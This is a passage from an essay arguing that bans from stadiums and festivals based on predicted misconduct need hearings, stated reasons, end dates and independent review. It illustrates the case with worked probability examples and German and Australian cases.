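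As in Gough's case, the solid evidence in the German and Australian cases was about the past. Nobody disputed that the supporter had been in the group or that Owens had made the remarks. The courts tested the predictions based on those facts much less strictly.

### Why a prediction needs more procedure

If stewards eject a man for throwing a bottle, video of the incident may later show that they were mistaken. Refusing someone entry because of a prediction leaves no similar evidence to check, so a hearing before the event is often the last chance to discover a mistake.

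The person facing exclusion also knows things that the organiser doesn't. The man who posted the threat can say that he was quoting a song, and the woman whose friends fought can say that she no longer sees them. Either may be lying, but the organiser can look up the song and ask whether she booked her ticket with those friends.

A hearing is of little use if people don't know the reasons for the prediction they have to answer. People refused entry to Tomorrowland could only guess whether a stolen bottle of gin was the reason. Police sometimes have to protect an informant, and a host that publishes its criteria may help real troublemakers evade them, but the host can usually give the gist of its reasons. For example, an organiser can tell someone that it has seen a threat posted under their name without revealing who reported it or how it searches for such posts.

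An end date matters because a prediction becomes outdated. The man's chance of throwing bottles again will probably fall over time, even though the fact that he threw them last summer won't change. Suppose his chance is 20 per cent this year and halves every year, and the organiser may refuse anyone whose chance is above 10 per cent. It can refuse him this year, but his chance will fall to 10 per cent next year and 5 per cent the year after. A three-year ban would therefore be too long, even though the prediction was right at the start.

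Under the German rules of 2021, a banned person who wanted the ban to end early had to request it and give reasons. That seems fair when the ban rests on conduct. If nobody has shown any misconduct, the ban should lapse unless the host can point to something new. Otherwise the banned person has to disprove a prediction while the ban prevents him from producing the evidence he needs.

Procedure can't make up for a poor screen, however. Suppose the organiser phones all 438 flagged applicants for 15 minutes each, which takes about 110 hours. If the calls clear half of the 398 harmless people and wrongly clear 4 of the 40 disrupters, the organiser will still refuse 199 harmless people to stop 36 disrupters. Only about 15 per cent of those refused would have caused trouble, compared with 9 per cent before the calls. The nineteen-year-old would gain least from her call, because the case against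 her rests on her age and postcode, and the organiser has both right. If nothing she could say would count as an answer, the organiser should doubt its ground for refusing her.

Osnabrück suggests that an independent officer whom the club doesn't employ should make the final decision. This is slightly odd coming from a club that also defends its right to decide who enters its stadium, but it is sensible. A host that can resell the ticket loses little by wrongly refusing someone, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether a refusal was wrong.

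Sometimes there is no time for a hearing before the event. If the police warn the organiser on Friday morning that a man is bringing a knife, the organiser should keep him out and hear his side on Monday, as the German court would allow. If the warning is only that he may climb on the stage, the organiser can let him in with a steward nearby and hold the hearing before next year's tickets go on sale.
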